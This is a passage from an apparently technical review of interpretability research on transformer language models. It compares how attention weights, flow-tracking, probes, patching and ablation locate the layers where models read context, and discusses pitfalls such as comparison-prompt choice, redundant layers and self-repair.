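The method can't distinguish the first two models, although layer 2 matters in only one of them. In the third, the plateau starts at layer 3, and the curve doesn't show that layer 4 normally reads the examples too. The plateau therefore gives a depth by which the model *can* have read enough. It also doesn't show processing within the examples, such as label words gathering information in early layers before the new sentence reads from them.

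To better locate the layers that use the context, Sia and colleagues switched off attention in one layer at a time. Translation suffered most when they did this at layers 15 to 18 of 32 in Llama 2 7B and layers 10 to 15 of 32 in GPT-Neo. GPT-Neo's plateau starts about ten layers later, so treating the plateau as the location of the task would place it much too high. But switching off a layer's attention also blocks its access to the new sentence and the translation so far, so the damage may have nothing to do with recognising the task.

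### Scrambling or freezing earlier words

In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) altered the hidden states of every token before the current one, including those of the question, instead of blocking attention to them. At a chosen layer k, they either replaced these states with noise of the same length or froze them, so that all later layers read the states from layer k. Noise removes all the information the states held at layer k, while freezing keeps it and only prevents further processing.

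The researchers tested three 32-layer models, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B, on three text tasks. They tested the maths model Llemma 7B on sums with single-digit numbers. None of the models had extra training.

| Task | Freezing earlier words | Replacing them with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Naming capitals | No real loss in the upper half | No real loss in the top 30% of layers |
| Arithmetic | No real loss in the upper half | No real loss only in the top 10% |
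| Questions about a paragraph (SQuAD) | No loss from about layer 20 in Llama 2, 25 in Yi and 30 in Mistral | No loss from layers 25–27 in Llama 2; Yi and Mistral never fully recover |
| Summarising news | Little or no loss in the upper layers | Clear loss in Llama 2 and Mistral, none in Yi's top layers |

The loss was larger when the answer depended on details spread over the prompt. In arithmetic every token matters, and skipping the attention step from any layer upward reduced Llemma's performance to chance. The capital questions depend on little more than the name of one country.

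Another test on the capital questions replaced the state of "Italy" with that of "France" from a separate prompt. When the replacement was made below roughly the top third of the layers, the models answered "Paris". When it was made higher up, they still answered "Rome", which suggests they had already extracted the information they needed from that state. *KVComm* (2025) reports a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, where the last token's state matters most in the later layers.

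Ben-Artzy and Schwartz conclude that models first gather information from earlier tokens and then process it internally. The gap between the freezing and noise results refines this slightly. In the capitals task, between about half and 70 percent of the way up, the earlier words seem to be fully processed while the last position still uses them. But noise may exaggerate this range, since random vectors can themselves disrupt the model when a head attends to them. Masking avoids that problem but changes the attention weights on the remaining tokens.

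### Training a model to live without the upper layers

These experiments make a cut that the model never encountered in training, so some of the loss may come from the cut being unfamiliar. In *Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding*, Jeon and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) with the cut in place. Answer tokens could attend to the prompt only in the first K layers, but to each other and the start marker in all 32. Without the start marker, the average score at K = 24 fell from 51.2 to 49.1, which is unsurprising because many heads attend to that marker by default.

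| Layers that can read the prompt (of 32) | Average | Reasoning | Maths | Code | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 51.4 | 57.8 | 46.6 | 74.6 | 36.1 |
| 24 | 51.2 | 58.0 | 45.3 | 75.4 | 33.9 |
| 20 | 49.9 | 56.1 | 42.9 | 75.5 | 32.3 |
| 16 | 45.4 | 44.0 | 40.6 | 71.0 | 29.9 |

The model scores almost as well on average when the top quarter of its layers has no access to the prompt. How many layers need the prompt depends on the task, as Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also found. Maths and instruction-following scores decline early, while code scores hardly change until K = 16. Reasoning scores fall sharply between 20 and 16 layers, partly because the score on DROP, a test with questions about a passage, falls from 50.7 to 35.9.

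Attention weights would have been a poor guide to the cut-off. On reasoning and knowledge tasks, the uncut model attended to the prompt most in layer 1, but most selectively in layers 13 and 14. Attention is still useful near the top, since the average fell to 47.2 when Oh and colleagues also stopped answer tokens from attending to each other above layer 24. This may help explain why summaries got worse in the noise experiments, which scrambled the text the model had already written as well as the article.

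Because the model was fine-tuned, the result shows only that 24 layers of access are enough for a model that has adapted to the limit. That model may have learned to read the prompt earlier than the original does.

### What do the later layers do instead?

If the upper layers need little from the context, one would expect them to work mostly on the current prediction. Csordás and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 70B (80 layers) by skipping one layer at a time on ten maths word problems and measuring how much every later layer's output changed. Write Δₗ for what layer l normally adds to the residual stream and Δ̄ₗ for what it adds when an earlier layer is missing:

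relative change = ‖Δₗ − Δ̄ₗ‖ / ‖Δₗ‖

If a layer normally adds (2, 0) and now adds (2, 1), the relative change is 0.5. They took the largest value over all positions and prompts so that a layer used only occasionally would still show up.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the later layers' outputs a lot. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less but affected the model's final prediction about as strongly. The upper layers therefore matter, but they make little use of each other's outputs. Consistent with this, the logit lens's predictions move quickly towards the final ones from about the middle of the model. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mainly refines the output distribution.

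In a variant of the experiment, they skipped a layer only at positions up to a certain point in the text and measured the effect on later positions. Apart from a few layers at the very top, skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect. So the model barely uses what those layers add at one word when it processes later words.

Skipping a layer at a position resembles freezing that position more than masking it. If layer 60 is skipped at "Spain", later positions can still read everything that layers 1 to 59 wrote there. The result is therefore compatible with the negation route in Gemma 3 12B, where the last position still reads from words like "Spain" in the second half of the model.

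Csordás and colleagues found no sign that models shift work to later layers on harder problems, whether these were harder maths problems or questions that chain more facts together. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated much of the analysis on Qwen2.5 models with 28 to 64 layers. They also found no consistent effect of difficulty, and no clear effect of training a model to write long chains of reasoning. The share of layers that did substantial work was roughly the same in larger models.

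That share depends heavily on how one measures it, though. For the instruction-tuned 14B model (48 layers, counted from 0) on grade-school maths, Hu and colleagues get three different boundaries:

| Where the boundary lies | Layer | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Layers start to strengthen the residual stream instead of erasing parts of it | 32 | 69% |
| The logit lens has closed half of its largest gap to the final prediction | 41 | 88% |
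| The logit lens shares over 30% of its top five tokens with the final prediction | 45 | 96% |

A claim that a model "uses two thirds of its depth" is hard to interpret without knowing which of these boundaries it refers to. The logit lens also works poorly on middle layers, so the later boundaries may be partly an artifact of the lens.

### Many layers make similar small changes

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each layer turns the hidden state, as the angle between the states before and after the layer. In Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, the first and last layers turn it by close to 90 degrees. The layers in between each turn it by a similar small angle for 99.6 percent of tokens. The hidden states of the other 0.4 percent hardly change in the middle layers, and the tokens the researchers checked from this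 group were the first in their documents. In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer turns the state by a smaller angle, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers.

They considered two explanations. The layers could be small steps along one smooth path, or many rough attempts at the same transformation whose errors partly cancel. Successive updates point in largely unrelated directions, which counts against a smooth path. If the layers' errors are independent, averaging n layers should make the squared error fall as 1/n. In about 200 data points from the Chinchilla models, the part of the loss that depends on depth fell as 1/n^1.2, with an uncertainty of ±0.3 in the exponent. In small networks trained to imitate smooth transformations, the exponent was about 3 once training had converged.

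If averaging is the right account, it is often better to look for a range of layers that handles a task than for a single layer. But the angles alone don't establish that the layers do the same job, because a layer that brings in "not" could turn the state as far as one that brings in "Spain". Liu and colleagues suggest that layers may form groups with different functions and average out errors within each group. Their causal tracing of a fact in Pythia-12B shows two such groups.

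### When a word absorbs its context too late

If later words stop taking information from an earlier word after a certain layer, any context the model adds to the earlier word above that layer goes unused. In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) propose that this causes many errors, of the kind programmers call race conditions. For example, a prompt might describe someone with a fishing rod seeing a bank, then ask whether the bank is a geographical feature. The model has to add the fishing rod context to its representation of "bank" before it uses that representation to process the question. Both processes run in parallel up the layers, and if the model uses the representation too early, it may interpret "bank" as the financial kind.

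They tested the idea mainly on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers. The three tasks involved ambiguous words, capitals that have moved according to the prompt, and people identified by profession whose gender is given in the prompt. Each item had one question with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". The model had to get both right, so guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. Adding as many as five irrelevant sentences sharply lowered accuracy on all three tasks.

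Several results suggest that the model no longer needs the context after about layer 20. Attention to the key word, such as "bank", peaks in the middle layers, and the logit lens begins to separate right from wrong answers at around layer 20. Lepori and colleagues blocked attention in groups of five layers. Blocking attention to the helpful sentence lowered accuracy and blocking attention to the irrelevant ones raised it, but only when the blocked layers were in about the first half of the model.

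To see which meaning of "bank" the model represented at each layer, researchers copied the word's hidden state into a separate prompt that leads the model to describe it. The right meaning appeared in later layers when the text contained irrelevant sentences. It was also less clear in questions that the model answered wrong.

The evidence for a deadline is stronger than the evidence for a race. The blocking experiment cut off the helpful sentence from every other word, including the question, so it doesn't show that the information has to pass through "bank". A weak meaning at "bank" could also mean that the word never absorbed its context properly, rather than that it did so too late. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts (2026)* finds the expected order when it patches prompts with misleading cues. In early layers, restoring a state works best at the changed words. In later layers,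 the best position moves to intermediate tokens and then to the position that gives the answer. But this is the typical order across prompts, so it doesn't show whether the order goes wrong in some of them, as a race condition would require.

Back-patching, the proposed remedy, would help to separate the two explanations. It takes a word's state from a later layer in one run of the model and inserts it at an earlier layer in a second run. This makes the right meaning of "bank" available early enough to be used if the word had acquired it too late, but provides nothing useful if the word never acquired it. Lepori and colleagues suggest back-patching while the model is running and, as a more basic repair, adding recurrent connections that would carry results from later layers back to earlier ones.

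Back-patching may well improve some answers to questions that chain two facts, but the layers where it works best are a poor guide to where the model combines the facts. *Layer-Order Inversion (2026)* attributes such gains to the inserted state strengthening weak recall in the early layers. The gains can also be unstable. *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions? (2026)* back-patched the last token's state in such questions and compared the result with a control that inserted a state from a question with a different answer. In one run, moving the state down by three layers beat the control by 7.7 percentage points and moving it down by nine layers beat it by 1.4. In the next run, with more questions, the margins were 2.8 and 8.8. In a third run, on new questions, the three-layer move beat the control by 8.6 points, while the nine-layer move did slightly worse than the control.

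## Do flow-tracking methods and interventions pick the same layers?

Most of the evidence for the routes and cut-offs described so far comes from interventions, which take many runs. Attribution and probes need far fewer, and could often replace interventions if they picked the same layers. In six studies that used both kinds of method on the same model, the methods agreed fairly well on the layers where information moves from one token to another, less well on individual heads, and often not at all when a probe only tested what a hidden state contains.

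### Heads found by patching and by attribution

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Earlier researchers used patching to identify the heads that handle the recipient task, the one about Mary and John at the store. Some of these heads detect that "John" appears twice, and others copy the remaining name to the last position. Ferrando and Voita tested whether Information Flow Routes identifies the same heads. They measured how often each head was active, meaning it had an edge in the graph.

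The routes consisted largely of heads from the known circuit but also included several others that were active in nearly every sentence. To see what these extra heads were doing, Ferrando and Voita computed routes for contrast prompts in which three different names each appear once. When they subtracted one set of frequencies from the other, the extra heads disappeared. Patching between the two kinds of sentence would tend to miss such heads.

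Heads that read from the previous token also disappeared in the subtraction, although the patching circuit includes some of them. Ferrando and Voita take this to mean that these heads aren't specific to the task. Another possible reason is easier to see in their second test.

In that test, the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. The patching study used contrast prompts in which the first year ends in "01". With these prompts, the subtraction removed almost everything, including the heads that compare the numbers. When the first year ended in "00" instead, the comparing heads stood out because they were less active in the contrast prompts. Ferrando and Voita argue that "01" is a poor contrast because the model still has to avoid "00". They also argue that patching is fragile because its results depend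 on such choices.

Patching results do depend on the contrast prompt, but the "01" result also shows a weakness in subtracting frequencies. A head may be equally active when it reads "32" and when it reads "01", yet add vectors that favour different answers. Patching can detect this because it replaces the vector itself, whereas a frequency records only that the head was active. Context-mixing scores have a similar limitation, since they all stayed the same when "now" replaced "not" in the two-number example. Previous-token heads may have disappeared for the same reason, since they pass on different names in the two kinds of sentence. Subtracting a contrast therefore finds heads that are active in one task but not the other, and it can miss heads that perform the same function on different input.

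Finding the known heads also isn't enough to reproduce the circuit. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, the routes did far worse than exact patching on the recipient task in this same model. Generic heads may be part of the reason, because they take up room in a small circuit even though values from the paired prompt would work almost as well as their own.

### Attention and knockout in the same layers

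*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) compares flow tracking and interventions in more detail on Laya, an encoder with 28 layers, numbered from 0. Laya answers a question about a text by choosing one of several options, each with a short name, such as "billing", and a one-sentence description. A marker token precedes each option, and the model computes the option's score at that marker.

To test whether Laya follows the names or the descriptions, they moved each name onto the next option's description. A version they had fine-tuned then chose the option with the right name but the wrong description in 66.9 percent of 320 questions. They call this the name shortcut. When they blocked the edges from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17, the shortcut rate fell to 16.2 percent, while accuracy on questions with the original names hardly changed, from 90.3 to 90.0 percent.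 On two sets of options they hadn't used to choose components, the shortcut rate also fell, from 75.0 to 19.4 percent.

Patching points to the same layers. Khan and colleagues copied the markers' states from the run with the original names into the run with the swapped names. On the option sets used to choose components, this closed 41 percent of the gap in the score margin after layer 15 and 90 percent after layer 16. On the other two sets, it closed 14 and 70 percent. Restoring the names' own states became less effective at the same point, because the markers already contained information from the swapped names.

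Attention also tended to be higher in the layers where blocking it had more effect. Khan and colleagues blocked attention from markers to their own names in each of 13 four-layer windows. The share of the markers' attention that went to those names had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the resulting fall in the shortcut rate. Neighbouring windows share two layers, so there are fewer than 13 independent data points.

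The single-layer results are more informative. Markers attend most to their names in layers 5, 6, 13, 16, 17 and 20. Blocking one layer at a time lowers the shortcut rate by at least five points only in layers 13, 16, 17 and 20, so high attention identifies all four layers that matter, along with two that don't. Information about the names may well reach the markers at layers 5 and 6, but it can reach them again in later layers. Before running the experiments, Khan and colleagues had predicted that the important reading would happen in layers 0 to 7, but blocking the edges there changed the rate by at most 0.6 points.

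Attention is a much worse guide to which *words* matter. The table compares the markers' attention, averaged over all layers and heads, with the shortcut rate after blocking the corresponding edges in layers 14 to 17.

| What the markers read | Share of their attention | Shortcut rate after blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 24.9% | 66.6% |
| Text and the separator after it | 23.1% | 67.5% |
| Own name and the colon after it | 8.2% | 16.2% |
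| Own description | 3.7% | 86.2% |
| Nothing blocked | – | 66.9% |

The markers attend three times as much to the question as to the name, yet blocking their attention to the question has no real effect. Blocking their attention to the text doesn't matter either, even in all 28 layers at once. Laya still needs the text to answer, so information from the text presumably reaches the markers through the words of the options. Blocking attention to the descriptions raises the shortcut rate, because the descriptions compete with the names.

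### Why the heads don't match

The agreement doesn't hold for individual heads. Across all 448 heads, attention to the name has a rank correlation of 0.01 with the effect of ablating the head. Head 1 in layer 16 gives the name 74.8 percent of its attention, more than any other head, but isn't among the 20 heads with the largest effects. Head 4 in layer 15 has the second-largest effect but gives the name almost no attention. Of the 20 heads with the largest effects, 16 give the name less than 3 percent of their attention.

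This comparison is less fair than the one by layer. For layers, Khan and colleagues blocked the same edges whose weights they had measured. For heads, they replaced a head's entire output with its average, which also removes what the head takes from other words and any processing it does at the name tokens before the markers attend to them. A head in layer 11 could easily matter in that way without a marker attending to the name through it. Blocking the marker's edge to the name in one head at a time would be a better test.

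Redundancy also weakens the match. If either of two heads can pass on the name by itself, attention can predict the effect of blocking the whole layer but not the effect of ablating one head. Laya seems to have a lot of this redundancy. Ablating the ten most important heads lowered the shortcut rate on the other two option sets only from 75.0 to 66.9 percent, far less than blocking the edges in four layers did.

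The choice of intervention matters at least as much as the choice between attribution and intervention. Here the two interventions, blocking and ablation, agree with each other much less than attention agrees with one of them. When Khan and colleagues ablated all the heads in one layer at a time, the shortcut rate fell by at least five points in layers 0, 2, 10, 11, 12 and 15. None of these is among the four layers that single-layer blocking identified. Layer 16 had the largest effect in the blocking test, at 41.2 points, but it also contains many of the heads that work against the name. Ablating the whole layer removes these heads along with the ones that support the name, so their effects partly cancel.

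A second version of Laya shows another limit of attention. Khan and colleagues had fine-tuned it on questions with random or swapped names, and it followed the name in only 11.2 percent of the sampled questions. Yet its attention to names was distributed over the layers almost exactly as in the first version, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The attention profile correctly indicates that this model still reads the names, since the shortcut rate rose to 55.9 percent when Khan and colleagues blocked the descriptions in layers 14 to 17. But the profile does not show that the descriptions normally outweigh the names.

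These results come from one architecture and four sets of familiar options. A language model wrote all the questions, and the average input has only 101 tokens. Khan and colleagues ranked the heads on 80 questions, and they caution that even the largest single-head effect, 8.8 points, is within the noise. The layer result is much stronger, since they found similar layers by blocking in all five versions of Laya they tested.

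The bracket models of Sharma and colleagues have one head per layer, so redundancy between heads can't complicate the comparison. At a closing bracket, the second layer's head puts at least 98 percent of its attention on the matching opening bracket, compared with a little over 1 percent if it attended evenly. Removing this edge nearly destroyed accuracy on distant pairs, so attention identifies the right layer, head and edge.

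Models trained on the same task can still use different layers. Another model, trained from different random weights, reached similar accuracy with the lookup in its first layer. Sharma and colleagues also trained four models to match a verb to its subject. In three of them, blocking one edge in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, part of the information moved in the first layer, and accuracy collapsed only when they blocked both layers.

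### Changing what a probe reads

To test whether the model uses a property that a probe can read, researchers can erase the probe's direction from the hidden state or push the state along it. The results depend heavily on where they do this and how strongly.

In the bracket models, erasing nesting depth did little harm. Probes can also read the distance between brackets, and erasing the directions they use for it does less damage than erasing the same number of random directions:

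| Directions removed (of 64) | Accuracy lost, probe's directions | Accuracy lost, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

The comparison with random directions shows that the edit was large enough to break the model. Despite the result of that edit, the model does seem to use distance. Removing 8 of the probe's dimensions from the second layer's queries and keys lowered the attention on the matching bracket by 0.778, and removing 32 lowered it by 0.890.

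The two tests may disagree because of timing. The probes read the output of the second layer, and Sharma and colleagues seem to have erased the directions there too. The second layer has already looked up the bracket by then, so erasing the information that guided the lookup can't affect it. "Unused" would then mean only that the information is no longer needed after this layer. The query and key result is also less certain than it looks, because they report no random comparison for it. Removing any half of the 64 dimensions might disrupt attention.

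Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, trained a probe at each layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct (32 layers) to distinguish numbers below 10 from numbers of 10 and above. The model's hidden states for the two groups lie further apart than the difference in the numbers' sizes would predict. Instead of erasing the probe's direction, Cacioli pushed hidden states along it while the model chose the larger of two numbers, and measured the change in the model's confidence (the gap between the logits of the two answers). As a control, Cacioli pushed the states by the same length in random directions.

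| Layer (of 32) | Change, probe's direction | Change, random directions | Ratio given in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.621 | 0.009 | 70 |
| 8 | 0.242 | 0.006 | 44 |
| 16 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 11 |
| 23 | 0.058 | 0.002 | 34 |
| 27 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 12 |

The change at layer 5 is about as large as the model's usual gain in confidence, 0.62, when the two numbers fall on different sides of 10. The geometry of the numbers is near its clearest at layer 23, where the change is less than a tenth as large. Cacioli concludes that the layers with the most interpretable geometry aren't the ones doing the computation. The paper says the change shrinks about 60-fold from layer 5 to layer 16, but its values give roughly 34-fold. The 60-fold figure matches the drop from layer 5 to layer 27.

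Even a 34-fold fall probably overstates how much less the model depends on the later layer. Cacioli scaled each push by the length of that layer's probe weights, which can shrink as hidden states grow. Suppose the two groups of numbers are 2 apart at one layer and 20 apart at another, and the probe's score has to change by 2 between the groups at each layer. The weight is then 1 at the first layer and 0.1 at the second. A push of 1 covers half the gap at the first layer, while a push of 0.1 covers only 0.5% of the gap at the second.

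The random pushes partly correct for this because they have the same length as the probe's push at each layer. Relative to the random pushes, the effect of the probe's push falls about 6.5-fold from layer 5 to layer 16 but only twofold from layer 5 to layer 23. The effect is still larger in the early layers, but layer 23 is hardly inactive. The direction also plays different roles at different depths, since the push raised confidence at layer 5 and lowered it at layer 8. The intervention was tested on only this model, and the change in confidence came on a task where the model was already at least 99.9 percent accurate.

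### A probe that works at every layer

The probe on the full hidden state of Chameleon-7B (32 layers, counted from 0) is the most accurate in these comparisons but the least informative. It distinguishes navigation questions from Boolean ones at every layer, and *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* attributes its perfect accuracy to vocabulary. The probe can tell the questions apart by words such as "left" and "forward" in navigation questions and "True" and "and" in Boolean ones, without any information about spatial reasoning.

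The paper's intervention gives much more specific results. It erases the direction between the average embeddings of image tokens and text tokens. Erasing it at layer 5 lowered accuracy by 27.6 points on navigation questions but raised it by 5.6 points on Boolean questions. At layer 20, the same intervention changed navigation accuracy by only 0.8 points.

The probe and the intervention agree much better when the probe is restricted to the direction that the intervention erases. The probe's accuracy then peaks at the layer where erasing the direction does the most damage. Such a probe can't rely on every difference in vocabulary, so its accuracy varies more with depth. This agreement doesn't hold in every model. BAGEL, another model for images and text, has separate pathways for understanding and generating images. A probe along the corresponding direction for its understanding pathway was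 73 percent accurate, well above random directions, but erasing that direction didn't hurt performance on spatial questions more than on the symbolic ones used as a control.

The intervention at layer 5 lowered Chameleon's accuracy, but it is less clear what the model lost. The navigation questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. Chameleon scored only about 41 percent before the intervention and about 14 percent after it. Losing track of a position would normally push accuracy towards 50 percent, so the intervention probably also made the model favour the wrong answer or fail to give one in the expected form. The direction does matter, since none of the random directions tested had as large an effect.

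### The best layer to probe and the best layer to patch

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, compared a probe with two interventions on the same sentences. In "John promised Mary to leave early", John leaves, but if "promised" is changed to "told", Mary does. A model that picks the nearest noun gets the "promised" version wrong. Qwen3-0.6B Instruct (28 layers) answered only 25 percent of such questions correctly, although a probe could read the right person from its hidden states 90 percent of the time.

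Lu and colleagues first pushed the hidden states along the probe's direction, at the layer where the probe worked best. This corrected none of the 18 wrong answers they tried to fix, at any strength, and reversed none of the 14 right answers they tried to change.

They then patched in whole hidden states from another sentence of the same type, at the positions of the two names and the second verb. To separate the effect of useful information from the effect of simply disturbing the model, they compared patches from sentences the model had answered correctly with patches from sentences it had answered wrongly. The gain in the table is the difference between the shares of wrong answers that these two kinds of patch corrected.

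| Model | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for patching | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B Base (16 layers) | 7 | 9 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-0.6B Base (28 layers) | 18 | 18–20 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct (28 layers) | 16 | 26 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct (40 layers) | 17 | 27 | 0.19 |

Patching therefore has a local effect where steering has none. The two results are compatible because a whole hidden state contains far more than one direction. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't use the probe's direction to produce its answer. They may be right, but they steered only at the probe's best layer, while patching worked best ten layers higher, so the steering test can't distinguish a wrong direction from a wrong layer.

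A null result can also come from a poor estimate of the direction. In Chameleon-30B (48 layers), erasing directions computed from the embedding table or from artificial inputs had no effect in 19 tests. When a direction was computed by running real images through the full model, erasing it in layers 12 to 23 lowered navigation accuracy by 33.6 points. In Laya, erasing a probe's direction changed the gap between the competing scores by 0.11 logits on average, less than erasing a random direction did. Khan and colleagues rightly draw no conclusion from that test.

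Lu and colleagues read the table as evidence that instruction tuning moves the usable form of the information about ten layers higher. There are several reasons to doubt that the shift is so large, or that the probe and patching agree so closely in the base models:

- They patched only from the probe's best layer upward. In the base models the effect was largest at or near the bottom of that range, and it could have been larger still below it.
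- In the smaller models, the probe seems to rely on the particular verb. All eight German "promised" sentences use the same one, for instance. When Lu and colleagues tested the probe on verbs it hadn't been trained on, its accuracy fell sharply in every model except Qwen3-14B.
- In Qwen3-14B, the probe works well over a wide range, from layer 12 to layer 25. Its best layer is 17 if it reads only the second verb, and 22 if it also reads one of the names. Patching has gains of 0.14 to 0.19 between layers 22 and 27, so the two ranges overlap.

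The study also uses only 48 sentences, split between three languages and two sentence types. It supports the narrower conclusion that the best layer for reading a property can differ from the best layer for changing the answer, but the distance between them depends a lot on the measurement method.

### What the matches have in common

Whether a cheaper method agrees with an intervention depends mostly on whether the two measure the same event:

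| Method | Where it matched an intervention | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Layers where Laya's markers read names; the lookup edge in the bracket models | Individual heads and the most-attended words in Laya |
| Information Flow Routes | Most heads in a known GPT-2 circuit | Generic heads, and heads that do the same job on different input |
| Probe on the full hidden state | No clear match | Chameleon-7B, where it works equally well at every layer |
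| Probe for one direction | The most important layer in Chameleon-7B | BAGEL's understanding pathway, and later layers in Llama 3 |

Attention weights and knockouts both concern the edge by which one token reads from another, so they have a good chance of agreeing on when information arrives. A probe measures what is present after a layer, which may have just arrived or may have been there earlier. Laya shows both cases. A probe can read an option's name as early as layer 0. A probe for whether that name correctly answers the question overtakes the matching description probe at layer 16, where blocking also has its largest effect. These two results coincide because whether the name is correct depends on information that the marker doesn't have at the start.

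The routes keep more of the vector than an attention weight does, but both methods measure how much a head contributes rather than whether the answer would change without it. The difference between these two measures is partly hidden in layer totals, which combine heads that can replace one another. This probably explains why attention works better for Laya's layers than for its heads, although the unequal head test makes it hard to say how much better.

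The methods that take less compute are most useful in practice for deciding where to intervene. In Laya, testing only the six layers with the most attention to names would have found all four layers that had a clear effect when blocked alone, with 6 tests instead of 28. Ranking heads by attention would have missed most of the heads whose ablation mattered, and probing for the option's name would not have ruled out any of the 28 layers.

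## When can an intervention point to the wrong layer?

An intervention can point to the wrong layer because its result also depends on the comparison prompt, the state the experimenter puts in, and how the rest of the model reacts. Each of these can create, hide or move a peak in a layer curve. This matters for the comparisons so far, which used interventions as the standard for judging methods that need less compute.

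### The comparison prompt and the score

Zhang and Nanda repeated the factual recall experiment of Meng and colleagues on GPT-2 XL (48 layers), using 145 pairs of prompts. They restored MLP outputs at the subject's last token in windows of five layers. When they hid the subject with noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16. When they replaced the subject with a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, the peak almost disappeared. Across window widths, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

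The noise result may still be correct. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J (28 layers), swapping words gave a sharper peak than adding noise did. The two methods also remove different information. Swapping the subject traces only what differs between the two subjects. Noise also hides what they share, such as being a landmark, and can therefore make more layers look important.

The result also depends on which words are changed. In the recipient task, three heads of GPT-2 small (12 layers) copy the right name to the answer. Changing the second mention of the giver's name revealed at most one of them, while changing the first mention of the giver's name and the recipient's name revealed all three with almost every method. The "01" and "00" prompts in the last section are another example.

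The choice of metric can also change which position seems to matter. When the input was corrupted with noise, restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token had 1.74 times the total effect of restoring them at its middle tokens if Zhang and Nanda measured probability, but only 0.77 times if they measured the logit difference. Measuring probability also missed a head in layer 11 of GPT-2 small (counted from 0) that works against the right name, because that name's probability was already down to 0.03 in the corrupted run. The head lowered it by 0.022, just short of the 0.027 needed for detection.

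Researchers can address this by repeating the experiment with several comparison prompts and stating which information each one changes. A peak that appears with only one prompt may still be real, but the claim should then be limited to the information that prompt changes.

### When two layers can do the same job

As described in the section on interventions, removing one of two interchangeable components has no effect, while restoring one has the full effect. If the model needs both, removing one has the full effect and restoring one has none. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use this difference between removing and restoring to work out how components combine. They also include a third arrangement, in which the components' contributions add up.

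Suppose that layers 10 and 12 of a 24-layer model together raise the right answer's score by 4 points:

| How the two layers combine | Score lost by removing one | Score gained by restoring one |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 4 |
| Both are needed | 4 | 0 |
| Layer 10 adds 3 points, layer 12 adds 1 | 3 or 1 | 3 or 1 |

If restoring a component has an effect but removing it does not, the component is probably interchangeable with another. If only removing it has an effect, it probably works together with another component. If both have an effect, it contributes independently.

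Most automated searches only remove components, so their result depends on the order of removal. Suppose either layer 10 or layer 12 is enough for the task. If the search removes layer 10 first, the output doesn't change, so it discards that layer. Layer 12 is now essential, so the search keeps it. If it had started with layer 12, it would have reported layer 10 instead. Gradient estimates that start from the clean run miss both layers, because removing either one alone has no effect.

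Running both searches adds little computation, but their cut-offs have to match. If the removal search ignores effects below 2 points and the restoring search ignores those below 0.5, layer 12 in the last row shows up only when restored, and the method wrongly labels it as interchangeable. Chen and colleagues add a score to detect this kind of mismatch. In the models they studied, interchangeable connections typically linked backup paths for the same function.

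### Layers that compensate for a missing one

A backup can also become active only after the experimenter removes something. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. They measured how many points each attention step's output added directly to the predicted word's score. They then replaced that output with one from another prompt and measured how far the word's score fell.

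In most layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, even though removing a layer can also disrupt later ones, which should make the fall at least as large. The two measures were closely correlated only near the top of the model. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more than usual, and some later MLP steps that normally lower the leading word's score lowered it less. In the middle layers, these reactions made up for about 70 percent of the lost score.

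Compensation on this scale can reverse the ranking of two layers. Suppose one layer contributes 3 points directly, and later layers make up for 70 percent of the loss when it is removed. Removing it then lowers the score by 0.9 points. Another layer that contributes 1.5 points will look more important if no later layer compensates for its removal.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. They define it as

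self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 points and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varies too much between tokens for a fixed correction to work. For some tokens, the model did better without the head.

Part of the repair doesn't come from any later layer reacting. Before computing the scores, the model divides the final state by a number S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the state shorter, so everything that remains counts for slightly more. If S′ is the new divisor, a removal that affects nothing else changes the score by

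(S/S′ − 1) × old score + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

With an old score of 10, a lost contribution of 0.5 and a state that is about 2 percent shorter (S/S′ = 1.02), the change is 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The rescaling alone offsets almost two fifths of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for up to about 30 percent of self-repair on average, but treat this as a rough figure. They recommend holding the divisor fixed and avoiding zero ablation, because zero ablation changes the length most.

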